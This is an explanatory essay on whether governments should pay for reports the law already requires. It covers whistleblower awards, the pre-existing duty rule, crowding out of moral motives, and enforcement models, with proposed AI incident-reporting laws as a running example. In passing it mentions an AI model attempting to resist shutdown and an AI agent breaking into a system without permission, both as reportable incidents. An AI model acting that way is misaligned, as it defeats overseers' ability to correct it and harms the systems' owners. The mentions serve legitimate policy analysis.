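# Paying for Reports the Law Already Requires: Rewards, Crowding Out and AI Safety Incidents

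## What it means to pay for a required report

Many laws require people and organisations to tell a public authority when a certain kind of event happens. Doctors must report some infectious diseases, carmakers must report safety defects, and a few recent laws require AI developers to report serious safety incidents. Lawyers call this mandatory reporting, and the person or organisation that must report is the duty-holder. Many duty-holders do not report. Governments have sometimes responded by paying either the duty-holder or somebody else who knows what happened. Payment may bring in reports that would otherwise never arrive, but it may also teach people to treat a legal obligation as a service they can charge for.

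Kim Gwang-ho, a safety engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, was paid for exposing the failure of Hyundai and its sister company Kia to make reports the law required of them. US law requires carmakers to report safety defects promptly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. According to Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021), which relied on Kim's law firm, Kim had evidence that the two companies were hiding a design flaw that made engines seize and catch fire. NHTSA concluded that they had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given it inaccurate information about the defects. In November 2020 the companies agreed to penalties of $210 million, of which they paid $81 million in cash. According to Nicodemus in Compliance Week, this settled claims that they had failed to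 report the defects in time. A year later NHTSA paid Kim $24.3 million, which was 30% of the cash and the most the law allows.

Some legislators want a similar arrangement for AI. In September 2026 Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, unveiled a package of AI bills (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). One would require city contractors to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours, and another would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that the city recovers from AI companies (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). An engineer at such a contractor might learn that an AI agent has broken into a system without permission, and that managers have let the 24 hours run out. If both bills became law, the contractor would have to report the break-in without payment, while the engineer might collect part of the fine for revealing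 the failure to report. The bills were still pending after the council's hearing on 5 October.

### The duty, and why so many duty-holders breach it

A reporting duty specifies who must report, which events count, which authority receives the report, how soon it is due and, usually, the penalty for not reporting. One example is the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the duty would fall on developers of models that the US Department of Commerce judges powerful enough to pose significant risks. Reportable events would include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a model's attempt to resist shutdown. Developers would have seven days from discovering an event to tell the Secretary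 of Commerce. When a deadline runs from discovery, a company that avoids looking for incidents may never have to report them, unless the law also punishes the failure to look.

Authorities often cannot find out on their own that a report is missing, because the party that should report the event is also the party that knows about it. When NHTSA announced Kim's award, Steven Cliff, then its deputy administrator, said that whistleblowers reveal serious safety problems "that are hidden from the agency". Fraud enforcement depends on insiders too. Whistleblower tips led to about 70% of the civil fraud money that the United States recovered between 1987 and 2023, nearly $53 billion, according to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025). Those tips came in under a system that pays for them, so the figure doesn't show how many would have come in without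 payment.

Reporting can also be expensive. Suppose a report costs the duty-holder an amount *C* in recalls, repairs and bad publicity, silence carries a penalty *F*, and the authority discovers the silence with probability *p*. A duty-holder who cares only about money reports when *C* is smaller than *p* × *F*. If we assume, purely for illustration, that Hyundai and Kia had a one in ten chance of being discovered, their $210 million penalty becomes an expected penalty of $21 million, or about $13 for each of the 1.6 million vehicles. Discovery would force a recall anyway, but including that raises the break-even cost of reporting only to about $15 a vehicle, which would cover very little engine repair. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and the company's reputation, which could change the answer, but it shows how a company could rationally stay silent despite a large fine.

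Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, but that fear of retaliation can also keep them quiet. They give the example of OpenAI. In May 2024 it emerged that the company was pressing departing staff to sign very broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Luskin describes a whistleblowers' letter to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements also forced staff to give up any whistleblower compensation. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

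Most missed reports probably result from neglect rather than concealment. A doctor who sees a notifiable infection gains nothing by hiding it, but the form takes minutes away from the next patient and nobody is likely to notice if it is missing. Neglect needs a different remedy from concealment. A small payment might get the doctor to fill in the form, but it would not have persuaded Hyundai to recall its engines.

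### Who receives the money

Arguments about paying for reports quickly go wrong when it is unclear who gets paid. The recipient could be the duty-holder, an insider who works for or with the duty-holder and knows of the event, or an outsider with no connection to the duty-holder.

| Who receives the money | Position in law | What the money buys | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The duty-holder | Must report; breaks the law by staying silent | An act that the law already demands | A fixed sum to a doctor for each notified case of a disease |
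| An insider | Often has no legal duty to report | Evidence that the duty-holder stayed silent or misreported | Kim Gwang-ho's $24.3 million |
| An outsider | Has no duty | Information about somebody else's breach | A New Yorker's share of the fine on an idling truck |

The top row is the only one in which the state pays someone for what that person already owes it, so the old legal objection to buying performance of an existing duty applies most directly there. The carmakers' duty to report to NHTSA did not apply to Kim. New Yorkers who film idling trucks have no duty to report them either, and *DEP will make idling complaint videos available online for violators* (Meyer, 2024) reports that they receive 25% of the fine when the complaint succeeds. The city code (American Legal Publishing) sets 25% as the maximum and allows payment only for evidence that the city did not already have.

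The rows overlap in some cases. A safety engineer who drafts the company's defect reports is legally an insider, yet the company can perform its duty only through people like that engineer. Some US states require every adult to report suspected child abuse, so they have no outsiders on that subject. The New York AI proposal would treat insiders and outsiders alike. According to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, any member of the public could file a complaint and receive 25% of what the city recovered.

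### Rewards, fees, lighter penalties and protection

A fee is a small fixed payment for each report, meant to cover time and paperwork. A reward is money paid because someone made a report, beyond what covers that time and paperwork. A payment can be called a fee and still be mostly reward, such as $500 for a five-minute form.

An award programme is a standing government scheme that pays insiders or outsiders for information, usually with a share of the penalty. The rules for Kim's award are typical. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), NHTSA may pay between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, provided that the sanctions exceed $1 million and the case arose from the whistleblower's original information. Because such an award depends on a breach, an engineer who persuades managers to report on time earns no award, though that engineer has arguably done more for safety than one who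 exposes the failure to report two years later.

A penalty reduction is a lighter sanction for a duty-holder that reports its own breach or incident. The government makes no payment, but a 40% reduction in a $10 million fine saves the company $4 million. A company that has an incident without breaking any rule faces no penalty for the incident, so a government cannot use a reduction to encourage it to report.

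Legal protection from retaliation forbids an employer to dismiss or otherwise punish someone for reporting. It removes some of the risk of reporting but offers no reward. US car-safety law provides both protection and payment. NHTSA pays the awards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator, deals with retaliation. Menin's remark that AI whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard" also covers both, and the New York package has a separate bill for each. In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act focuses on retaliation against people who work for AI companies. It was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

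Governments can combine rewards, protection and penalty reductions. The US Department of Justice recently began paying insiders $10,000 to $30,000 for original information that leads to criminal fraud charges. It can pay them before the case ends, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Fraud Division's Whistleblower Incentive Program* (2026), and people who played a minor part in the fraud may still qualify. The department can also refuse cooperation credit, its form of penalty reduction, to a company that retaliates against the informant.

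In the earlier arithmetic, a fee or reward for the duty-holder lowers *C*, the net cost of reporting. So does a penalty reduction, if *C* includes the fine that a confession would bring. An award to an insider raises *p*, the chance that silence comes to light, without changing *C*. Protecting insiders also raises *p*. In principle, an award could work even if nobody claims it, because a company that knows its engineers could earn millions by talking has more reason to report first.

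### Crowding out, and the two questions

The arithmetic so far assumes that duty-holders have no moral motive to report. Real people also report because they think they should, but that motive may not last once money is offered. Crowding out is the weakening of a moral or social motive when somebody offers money for the same act. Underhill (2019), in *Money That Costs Too Much*, distinguishes absolute crowding out, where the motive shrinks, from relative crowding out, where money becomes the main reason for acting whether or not the motive remains.

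We can't predict from either form alone how many reports will arrive. Suppose a doctor will put up with $30 worth of inconvenience out of a sense of duty, and that any payment wipes out that sense of duty. A $50 payment would still make the doctor more willing to report, but a $10 payment would make the doctor less willing. Underhill complains that legal scholars tend to reserve the term "crowding out" for incentives that backfire outright, and so miss cases in which behaviour improves but something else gets worse, such as the quality of the work or people's willingness to do similar things unpaid. Underhill also found that most legal worries about crowding out were speculative, because few researchers had studied real legal schemes in the field.

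Many of the familiar worries about payment crowding out good motives come from blood and organ donation, which is an imperfect analogy for required reporting. In *Flynn v. Holder*, a 2012 case that Underhill discusses, the US government defended its ban on paying bone marrow donors partly by arguing that payment would undermine voluntary donation, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban for marrow that surgeons draw from the hip. But marrow donors have no duty to give, whereas a duty-holder is already required to report, often under threat of a fine, and by Underhill's definition penalties can crowd out good motives too. Payment may therefore have less good motive left to crowd out, or the legal requirement may itself sustain a sense of obligation that payment would weaken. The analogy is closer for insiders, who often have a real choice about whether to speak.

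All this leaves two questions. Does payment reduce reporting? And is payment wrong even if it does not?

Researchers can use experiments and records to answer at least some questions about how payment affects reporting, provided they measure more than total reports, which could rise even if payment caused other problems. Paying for reports of one notifiable disease might draw effort away from reporting the unpaid ones. Insiders might wait until a breach is large enough to earn an award, or go to the regulator when talking to their manager would have fixed the problem sooner.

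The second question would remain whatever the data showed. Paying the duty-holder means giving public money to someone for obeying the law while others obey it unpaid, and sometimes the recipient will be the party whose carelessness caused the event. Some objections to payment fall under neither question. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, the US Chamber of Commerce's testimony on the New York bills, Tomkowitz (2026) criticizes their "whistleblower bounty provisions" because, added to civil penalties and private lawsuits, they would expose companies to litigation and uncertainty. This objection concerns the burden of enforcement, and it would apply equally to a scheme that didn't weaken anyone's sense of moral duty.

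New York's idling programme shows that payment can draw objections even when reports are increasing. Complaints rose from 49,000 in 2022 to 124,000 in 2024, and the city upheld 95% of them, according to WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts*. The programme paid complainants throughout, so the rise doesn't show how much payment contributed, but nothing here suggests that payment reduced reporting. One complainant had made $895,737, and James Gennaro, who chairs the council's environmental committee, objected that the programme "has become an occupation". These complainants had no duty to report, but paying a doctor or company that did have one raises a legal objection as well as a moral one.

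## Legal arguments against paying people to obey the law

In contract law, courts generally enforce a promise only if the person receiving it gives something of value in return, which lawyers call consideration. Under the pre-existing duty rule, doing only what one already had to do is not consideration, so courts generally won't enforce a promise to pay for it. Suppose a health official promises a doctor $50 for reporting a case of measles that the law already requires the doctor to report. If the official then refused to pay, a doctor who sued would probably lose.

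Judges also had practical reasons for the rule. They feared that people would refuse to do their duty until somebody paid them. In the English case *Harris v Watson* (1791), a sailor sued for extra wages that the captain had promised while the ship was in danger. Lord Kenyon rejected the claim, because sailors who could enforce such promises might let a ship sink unless the captain met their demands. Judges also objected to paying people twice for the same work, such as rewarding a police officer for arresting a robber when the officer's salary already covers the arrest.

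The worry about paying twice doesn't apply well to many reporting duties. Doctors in private practice, for example, must report some infections, and nobody pays them to do it. Even if their licence, which protects them from unlicensed competitors, is granted in exchange for duties like this one, doctors who report are still worse off than those who never do, because both hold the same licence and reporting takes time.

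The rule governs which promises courts enforce, so it doesn't stop a legislature from paying for required reports by statute. A doctor who claims under such a statute needs no contract. Parliament enacted one in 1889 that paid doctors for compulsory notices of infectious disease. Legislators may still find the judges' reasons persuasive as policy arguments.

### Who could claim the reward for the Eubank robbers

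In *Denney v. Reppert* (1968), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky chose among several people claiming the same reward by asking what each was already obliged to do. In June 1963 three armed men robbed the First State Bank of Eubank, Kentucky, of more than $30,000. Two state policemen and a deputy sheriff, Tilford Reppert, caught them the same day and recovered the money. The Kentucky Bankers Association had advertised $500 for the arrest and conviction of each bank robber, or $1,500 in all. It could not decide who deserved the reward, so it asked a court to decide.

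Four bank employees had described the robbers to the police and given other details of the crime. The court praised their courage but awarded them nothing, because in helping the police they had "performed a duty to the bank and the public". Four people named Reynolds, who said they had given the officers valuable information, also received nothing, because they had never filed a claim with the association. The state policemen could not claim the reward for an arrest that their job required, and they did not try. Reppert was a deputy in Rockcastle County, but the arrest took place in Pulaski County, where he had no legal duty to make one, so he received the whole $1,500.

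Although three officers made the arrest together, only the one outside his own county could be paid, because a reward is meant to buy help that the public could not already count on. The bank staff are a harder case because their duty came from their jobs, not from a statute about reporting robberies. The court relied on older decisions that treat employees like officials for this purpose, including an 1842 Illinois ruling that a bank director could not share a reward for the arrest of the person who robbed the bank.

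English judges had been more generous in *England v Davidson* (1840). A householder offered £50 for information leading to the conviction of whoever had broken into his house. A constable of the district supplied it, and the householder refused to pay, arguing that a constable had to do this anyway. The court let the constable claim. Lord Denman reasoned that a constable may perform services that the office does not demand, and that judges should not strike down a contract on public policy grounds unless those grounds are very clear. Abankroh's *Gibbons v Proctor* (2023) summarises an 1891 case in which another English police officer won a £25 reward, though the summary concerns whether the colleagues who passed on the information were the officer's agents. In *Bank of Minneapolis v. Griffin* (1896), the Illinois Appellate Court allowed a man who investigated crimes for a railroad company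 to collect a reward for a criminal's arrest, finding that his job did not make the payment contrary to public policy.

The Kentucky judges in *Denney* and the English judges in *England* both asked essentially whether the claimant had done more than the job required. They disagreed about how much a job requires. A constable's general duty to fight crime has unclear limits, but a modern reporting law usually names the event, the authority and the deadline, so it is easier to see what would count as doing more. Congressman Moran's AI bill, for example, would give developers seven days to report. A payment for reporting on the first day, or for reporting events the bill does not list, would be for something the developer was not required to do.

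### The auditor who sued over his own audits

Many award programmes have their own version of the rule. They pay only for information given voluntarily, which can exclude people who were already legally required to give it. How many people this excludes depends on what "voluntarily" means, and American judges have disagreed about that.

The best-known dispute arose under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. In the 1990s, a private person could bring a suit based on already public allegations only if they were an "original source", meaning someone who had direct and independent knowledge of the information and had voluntarily given it to the government before suing.

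Harold Fine, the claimant in the Ninth Circuit's *United States ex rel. Fine v. Chevron* (1995), had spent almost ten years as an audit manager for the Department of Energy's inspector general, whose office looks for fraud and waste in the department and among its contractors. He left in 1992, apparently unhappy that his superiors had not acted on every violation he reported, and filed seven suits within a year. Two of them, one against Chevron and other companies and one against the University of California, reached this federal appeals court. Both relied on published audit reports, so the outcome depended on whether Fine had given the government his information voluntarily.

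Nine of the eleven judges ruled against Fine, though not all for the same reason. Judge Hall's main opinion held that Fine's disclosure was not voluntary because the government paid him to disclose fraud. Fine had argued that disclosure is voluntary unless a subpoena compels it, and cited a remark by Senator Grassley, the sponsor of the 1986 amendments to the Act. The court answered that Grassley had given one example of involuntary disclosure without claiming it was the only one. Fine also pointed out that a 1989 executive order required every federal employee to disclose fraud, so the court's reading might exclude them all. The court left that question open and said it was enough that the government had employed Fine specifically to disclose fraud.

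The government's brief, which the main opinion quoted at length, raised the old fears about holding back and paying twice. It predicted that auditors who could sue would spend working hours on cases likely to pay, hide evidence from their superiors and race to court before investigations were ready. It also predicted that defendants would attack auditors' testimony as bought. Judge Trott compared such auditors to the private tax collectors of pre-revolutionary France, who kept whatever they collected beyond what the state required. The government had an interest in the outcome, and the opinion gave no example of an auditor who had behaved this way. The government's predictions are still believable, because an auditor can use its powers to obtain evidence and then decide how much of it superiors see.

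Judge Leavy, dissenting, thought the court had distorted the meaning of an ordinary word. He had a legal duty not to jaywalk, he wrote, but still chose freely not to do it. He added that Congress could easily have excluded government auditors by name, that the government could take over any such suit, and that auditors' duty of loyalty already required them to give the government the first chance to act. Judge Kozinski replied that a test based on people's real motives would be unworkable, since almost anyone could claim to have reported out of conscience. He also argued that Congress had not meant the government to buy information it already owned.

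The majority's reading seems the better one for people in Fine's position, but the court acknowledged in its main opinion that some fraud may go unpunished if the auditor who found it cannot sue and the government does nothing. The court also sharply distinguished Fine from employees of private companies, whose possible awards were "staggeringly large, as well they should be", because those employees risk their jobs. Kozinski made the related point that an inspector general's staff are insulated from the agency's chain of command and need less encouragement to speak.

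Later cases made the boundary less clear. In *Hagood* (1996), the same court accepted a lawyer for the Army Corps of Engineers as an original source, even though the lawyer had a professional duty to tell superiors what the law required. Judge Kleinfeld, dissenting in the Ninth Circuit's *United States ex rel. Biddle v. Board of Trustees*, could not see how to reconcile *Hagood* with the court's ruling against another claimant, Paul Biddle. Many government employees seem to have some duty to speak up, and judges must decide when that duty is central enough to the job to rule out an award.

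### Compliance officers and the 120-day wait

The SEC's award programme has a more detailed rule, set out in eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*. A tip does not count as voluntary if the informant already had a legal duty to report the information to the SEC, or owed the report under a contract with the SEC or certain other authorities, or under a court or administrative order. An ordinary employment contract clause that tells staff to report misconduct to their manager doesn't disqualify them, because they owe that duty to their employer. This exclusion is narrower than the one in *Fine*, where the duty that mattered came from the job.

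Timing can also make a tip involuntary. An informant must come forward before the SEC or another listed authority asks them about the subject, and a request counts even if it has no legal force. The SEC has no reason to pay people for answering its questions. Staff at the SEC (2024) denied an award under this rule to a claimant who had received a request through a former employer before sending in any information.

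A separate part of the rule covers compliance officers, who check that a company obeys the law. They usually have no personal duty to report to the SEC, so the voluntariness test would not bar them from an award. But an award also requires independent knowledge or analysis, and the rule does not count information they obtained through their work as independent. This exclusion covers employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, outside firms that do the same work, and firms hired to investigate possible violations. It also covers directors and officers who learned of misconduct from someone else's allegation or through the company's reporting procedures.

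Companies had lobbied the SEC about how awards would affect internal compliance. In its release adopting the award rules, the SEC (2011) counted more than 240 comment letters and about 1,300 form letters, and many commenters discussed this issue. If compliance officers could collect awards for reporting what colleagues told them, the colleagues might stop telling them anything, and the company might never learn of problems it could have fixed.

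The exclusion has three exceptions. A compliance officer can claim a reward if there is a reasonable basis to believe that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The officer can also claim if there is a reasonable basis to believe that the company is obstructing an investigation. Otherwise, the officer must wait until 120 days after giving the information to the company's audit committee, its chief legal or compliance officer, or a supervisor. If those people apparently already knew, the 120 days run from when the officer received the information. The first exception's focus on financial injury suits a securities regulator, but a safety regulator that copied it would leave out injuries to people.

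The US anti-money-laundering programme treats compliance staff differently. It belongs to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces laws requiring banks to report suspicious transactions. FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), a proposed rule published in April, implements a statute whose definition of who may claim an award expressly includes people who told their employer about a violation "as part of the job duties". Fine, by contrast, was disqualified under the Act he invoked because he was doing his job.

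The difference is smaller in practice, because the proposal would make audit and compliance employees wait 120 days after obtaining information before sending it to FinCEN. Officers, directors and partners who learned of it through internal reporting would also have to wait. Cooley's *FinCEN Proposes New Rules for AML Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* calls this one of the most consequential provisions for financial institutions. FinCEN says the wait would let companies with strong compliance programmes assess a problem, fix it and perhaps disclose it themselves. FinCEN's 120 days would start when the officer learns of the problem. The SEC's normally start when the officer tells someone senior, so an officer who tells nobody never becomes eligible by waiting.

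The programme is not yet paying anyone. Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026) reported on 30 November that FinCEN was accepting tips but would not process awards until the rule was final. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, objects to the proposed definition of "voluntary". According to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed Rule* (2026), the group fears that FinCEN might disqualify people who first took their information to a third party or an internal channel.

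### Why most insiders can still claim

These rules restrict the duty-holder most. Under FinCEN's proposal, for example, only individuals can be whistleblowers, so a bank could not collect an award for filing a report late or for confessing that it had filed none, though an engineer or analyst at the bank could collect one. Legal 500 gives the example of a compliance officer who keeps warning that the bank is not filing the reports of suspicious activity that the law requires of it, and is told that the customer is too profitable to disturb.

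*Denney* does not seem to apply to insiders who report their employers. The Kentucky court refused a reward to bank employees whose duty came from their jobs, but those employees were helping their employer catch the people who had robbed it. Someone who reports an employer to a regulator, as Kim Gwang-ho did, is not doing what the employer hired them for, and may lose the job for it.

A legislature can upset this arrangement by accident. If it gives a named safety officer a personal duty to file reports, a rule like the SEC's would bar that officer from an award for the information in them. A law that required every employee to report directly to the authority could disqualify the whole staff. Fine's argument about the 1989 executive order raised the same problem, and the court avoided it. Legislators who want both a broad reporting duty and awards for insiders would have to write the eligibility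 rule themselves, as Congress did for money laundering.

### Moral objections to paying

Critics who accept that a legislature may pay for required reports can still think it wrong to do so. The simplest complaint is that payment is unfair to people who reported without it. If one hospital has spent years reporting every infection at its own expense and another has rarely reported any, a grant to improve reporting at the second would reward its neglect. This is a strong objection to paying only the people who have been breaking the law, and it also applies to penalty reductions, which can benefit only those with something to confess.

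This argument is weaker against a fee for every report. Reporting takes time, and where nobody enforces the duty, only those who comply bear that burden. The unpaid system is therefore already unfair, and a fee would shift some of the burden to the public, which benefits from the reports. A payment well above the cost of reporting is harder to defend, because the hospital with the most infections or the company with the most accidents would receive the most money. The money for awards to insiders normally comes from the offender. FinCEN notes that Congress guaranteed its whistleblowers at least 10% of the penalties collected partly because this costs taxpayers nothing.

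Another objection is that payment invites bargaining. A duty-holder who expects money might wait for a better offer, as Lord Kenyon feared the sailors would. But a fee that the law fixes in advance leaves little to bargain over, particularly if a late report earns nothing and brings a penalty. The risk is greater when the payment is a share of the fine, because the fine may grow while the informant waits. Programmes counter this by refusing to pay for information the government already has, so an insider who waits may lose the reward to a faster colleague. This can also lead people to report too early, which was one of the government's complaints about auditors in *Fine*.

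The law already tolerates some bargaining over information. Underhill describes a long line of cases in which defendants objected to testimony from informants who had received lighter sentences or dropped charges in exchange. Courts have usually allowed the testimony if prosecutors disclosed the deal, and some judges warned that relying on altruism alone would leave crimes unsolved. Those informants often had no prior duty to talk, so the cases don't settle whether a company should be paid for a report the law already requires. But they do suggest that judges respond to an informant's mixed motives by checking the information rather than refusing it.

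The objection that troubles many people most is that payment makes a duty look optional. On this view, a doctor offered $50 for a report may see reporting as a service and feel free to decline if they don't want the money. Surveys find that people dislike rewards for obligations, so the concern is not confined to philosophers. But payment and compulsion often go together without much confusion. American courts pay jurors a small daily sum and can fine people who ignore a summons, and few people conclude that jury service is optional. A duty may also look optional if the state never enforces it, because a doctor could reasonably infer that an authority that has never penalised a missed report doesn't consider reporting very important.

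Underhill argues against banning incentives merely because they might crowd out good motives, and would judge government schemes by the harm they do, such as causing inefficient behaviour or hurting third parties. Missed reports can hurt third parties. Whether paying for reports would lead to more or fewer missed reports depends on how people respond to being paid for something they already feel bound to do.

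## How payment could weaken a duty: theory and general evidence

The calculation for Hyundai and Kia assumed a company that cares only about money. Many duty-holders also feel some obligation to report, and payment may change how strongly they feel it. Suppose that a party reports when

*R* + *M* + *pF* > *C*

*R* is the reward for reporting. *M* is the moral or social motive, measured as the largest sum the party would give up to do its duty or be seen doing it. As in the earlier calculation, *pF* is the expected fine for silence and *C* is the cost of reporting, which here includes the party's time and any penalty the report brings. Crowding out means that *M* falls when somebody offers *R*.

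A doctor might lose $100 worth of time and patients' goodwill by reporting an infection, but might face an expected fine of only $60 for staying silent.

| Situation | *R* | *M* | *pF* | Total | Does the doctor report? (*C* = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward | 0 | 50 | 60 | 110 | Yes |
| Small reward | 20 | 15 | 60 | 95 | No |
| Larger reward | 40 | 15 | 60 | 115 | Yes |
| Reward withdrawn | 0 | 15 | 60 | 75 | No |
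| Higher expected fine, no reward, no moral motive | 0 | 0 | 105 | 105 | Yes |

The $20 reward reduces the doctor's moral motive by $35, so the total falls by $15 and the doctor stops reporting. If any payment at all cuts *M* to 15, the doctor won't report for any reward up to $25. A $40 reward makes the doctor report again, but raises the total by only $5. This is partial crowding out, in which the payment works but much less well than its size suggests. An authority that only counted reports would notice nothing wrong until it stopped paying. The fourth row assumes that the moral motive doesn't recover after payment stops, which is probably the weakest assumption in the example. In the last row, the expected fine alone exceeds the cost of reporting, so even a doctor with no moral motive reports without payment.

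Doctors differ in how strongly they feel a moral duty to report, and this affects the total number of reports. Suppose five doctors have a moral motive of 50 and another five have none, with the other numbers as before. Without payment, the first five report. At $20 nobody does. At $30 the first five report again, but the authority is paying for reports it used to get free. The other five report only when the reward passes $40. So payment can do the least damage where hardly anyone reports, because few people there have a strong moral motive to weaken.

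### Lighter sanctions and larger awards

An authority can raise *pF* by finding more of the silent parties, but this is expensive. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how lighter sanctions for people who confess can reduce that expense. In their model, a violator can confess and pay a sanction *r*, or keep quiet and risk the full sanction *s*, which an inspector imposes with probability *p*. A violator who cares only about money confesses if *r* is no larger than *p* × *s*. If the full sanction is $100,000 and the chance of inspection is 10%, such a violator will confess when the sanction for confessing is $10,000 or less.

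Suppose there are 1,000 factories, 300 of which have broken a rule, and each inspection costs $1,000. Without confessions, inspecting one factory in ten costs $100,000. If the 300 violators confess, the inspectors need to visit only one in ten of the other 700, which costs $70,000. A violator who confesses loses $10,000 for certain, while one who stays silent has a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000. The expected loss is the same, so breaking the rule is no more attractive than before, and violators who dislike risk prefer to confess.

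The scheme depends on the inspections, because if *p* is zero, no violator will pay to avoid a sanction they would never face. Many laws also punish the failure to report. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a US environmental statute under which failing to report a release of hazardous substances can bring a fine or prison on top of any penalty for the release.

If the authority sets *r* well below *p* × *s*, violators still confess, but breaking the rule becomes cheaper. The inequality also allows *r* to be negative, which would mean paying the violator. Consider a factory that can spend $800 a year to cut its yearly chance of a chemical spill from 10% to 5%. If every reported spill brings a $20,000 sanction, the precaution saves an expected $1,000 and is worth taking. If the government instead pays $5,000 for each report and drops the sanction, the precaution costs $800 and also loses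 the factory $250 in expected rewards. The factory might still take the precaution, since spills are expensive in other ways, but the law would discourage it.

This problem arises only when those who must report an event can influence how often it happens. Doctors don't cause the measles cases they report, and a fee won't give them a reason to spread the disease. Carmakers and chemical companies influence how many defects and spills they have to report, so paying them for reports also rewards them for having defects and spills.

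Awards to insiders create a similar risk if they exceed the sanction. Suppose a breach costs the company $100,000 and the employee who reports it receives $150,000. The two could stage a breach, report it and share a $50,000 profit. Programmes that pay a share of the money collected, as NHTSA does, avoid this because the award is always smaller than the sanction. A violator could still ask a friend to claim a 30% award and hand it over, which would cut the sanction to 70%. By Kaplow and Shavell's comparison, that is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 70%. A fixed award could exceed the sanction, so it should be kept below the smallest sanction that might follow.

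Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, asked how small an award could be and still deter violations. The answer depends on how much the violator gains compared with the sanction, how much the insider suffers for speaking up, and how likely a report is to succeed. One result is that reports of minor violations may need larger awards. If a company would gain $20,000 from a breach that carries a $100,000 sanction, a 20% chance of exposure is enough to deter it. If the law treats the breach as minor and sets the sanction at $40,000, the chance must rise to 50%, and persuading enough insiders to report takes a larger award. But an award set at 30% of the sanction would shrink from $30,000 to $12,000. A reporting law with a low fine for silence would have this problem.

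Givati also suggested that a young employee at a start-up may need a larger award than a car worker close to retirement, because the younger employee has more future earnings to lose. The regulations that the SEC and the US tax authority used to set their percentages mentioned none of the three factors. In an earlier model, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), the best award does not rise steadily with the insider's personal cost or with the risk of false reports. The later model's results may differ because it assumes that the goal is deterrence and calculates the cheapest way to achieve it, whereas a government free to choose its goal might give up on deterring some violations when informants become too expensive.

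Larger awards have other drawbacks. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, conclude that where retaliation is severe, a programme needs bigger awards, tougher penalties for false reports, and courts accurate enough to tell true reports from false ones. They add that false reports have not been a major problem in several American programmes. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, models an employer who may decide against hiring a productive worker for fear that the worker will later claim an award.

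Awards also change where insiders take a problem first. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), as the award offered from outside the company grows, staff become more likely to report a problem internally, then less likely, until internal reporting disappears. One possible explanation for the initial rise is that companies that fear an outside report try harder to hear about problems early. The best award in the model balances the harm that internal reports let companies prevent against the lawbreaking that outside reports deter.

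None of Givati's three factors is a moral motive, and the violators in Kaplow and Shavell's model compare only sanctions. An authority that used such models to set a payment would be assuming that the payment does not change *M*.

### Why the moral motive might fall

People can learn something about a task, or about whoever is offering to pay for it, from the offer itself. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, recall an earlier model in which a parent or employer who offers a strong reward may reveal bad news about the task or about the child's or worker's ability. They thought this explanation suited child-rearing and the workplace better than blood donation or voting, where the organisation offering the reward has no such private knowledge.

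Reporting duties may fit the explanation rather well, because the authority knows how seriously it intends to pursue people who fail to report, and duty-holders don't. A doctor who hears that the health department has started paying for reports may conclude that the department has given up on fines and that reporting has become optional. The doctor might then stop reporting because the expected fine looks smaller, even though their sense of duty is as strong as before.

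In Bénabou and Tirole's own model of reputation, people do good deeds partly because they care about the cause, partly for any money on offer and partly to look public-spirited and not greedy. Observers see the deed but have to guess the motive. An unpaid generous act is good evidence of caring about the cause, but a paid one earns less credit because it might come from a love of money.

In the model, if people's concern for the cause and their appetite for money vary independently, observers give credit for extra effort in proportion to 1/(1 + θ²*y*²). Here *y* is the size of the reward, and θ measures how much people differ in their appetite for money relative to how much they differ in their concern for the cause. If θ is 1, a reward of 1 in the model's units halves the credit and a reward of 2 cuts it to a fifth. Observers also begin to suspect greed. Where people care enough about their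 reputation, the lost credit outweighs the money over some range of rewards, and the total number of good deeds falls. If θ is large and people mind seeming greedy even slightly, the fall begins with the first small payment.

Payment also gives people an excuse for not acting. In the model, those who don't act when money is offered look less greedy than average. A doctor who ignored a paid reporting scheme could seem uninterested in the money, whereas without payment the same silence would have looked negligent.

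A legal duty changes this reasoning in two ways. Bénabou and Tirole treat a fine as a negative reward, which obscures a person's motives just as a payment does. Somebody who reports under threat of a fine may therefore already get little credit for it, so payment has little to take away. And often only the authority knows that a report exists, so the reporter has few people to impress. But in the model, people also care about self-respect. They forget their exact motives and later judge themselves by what they did, so payment could reduce the self-respect they gain even from an act that nobody else saw.

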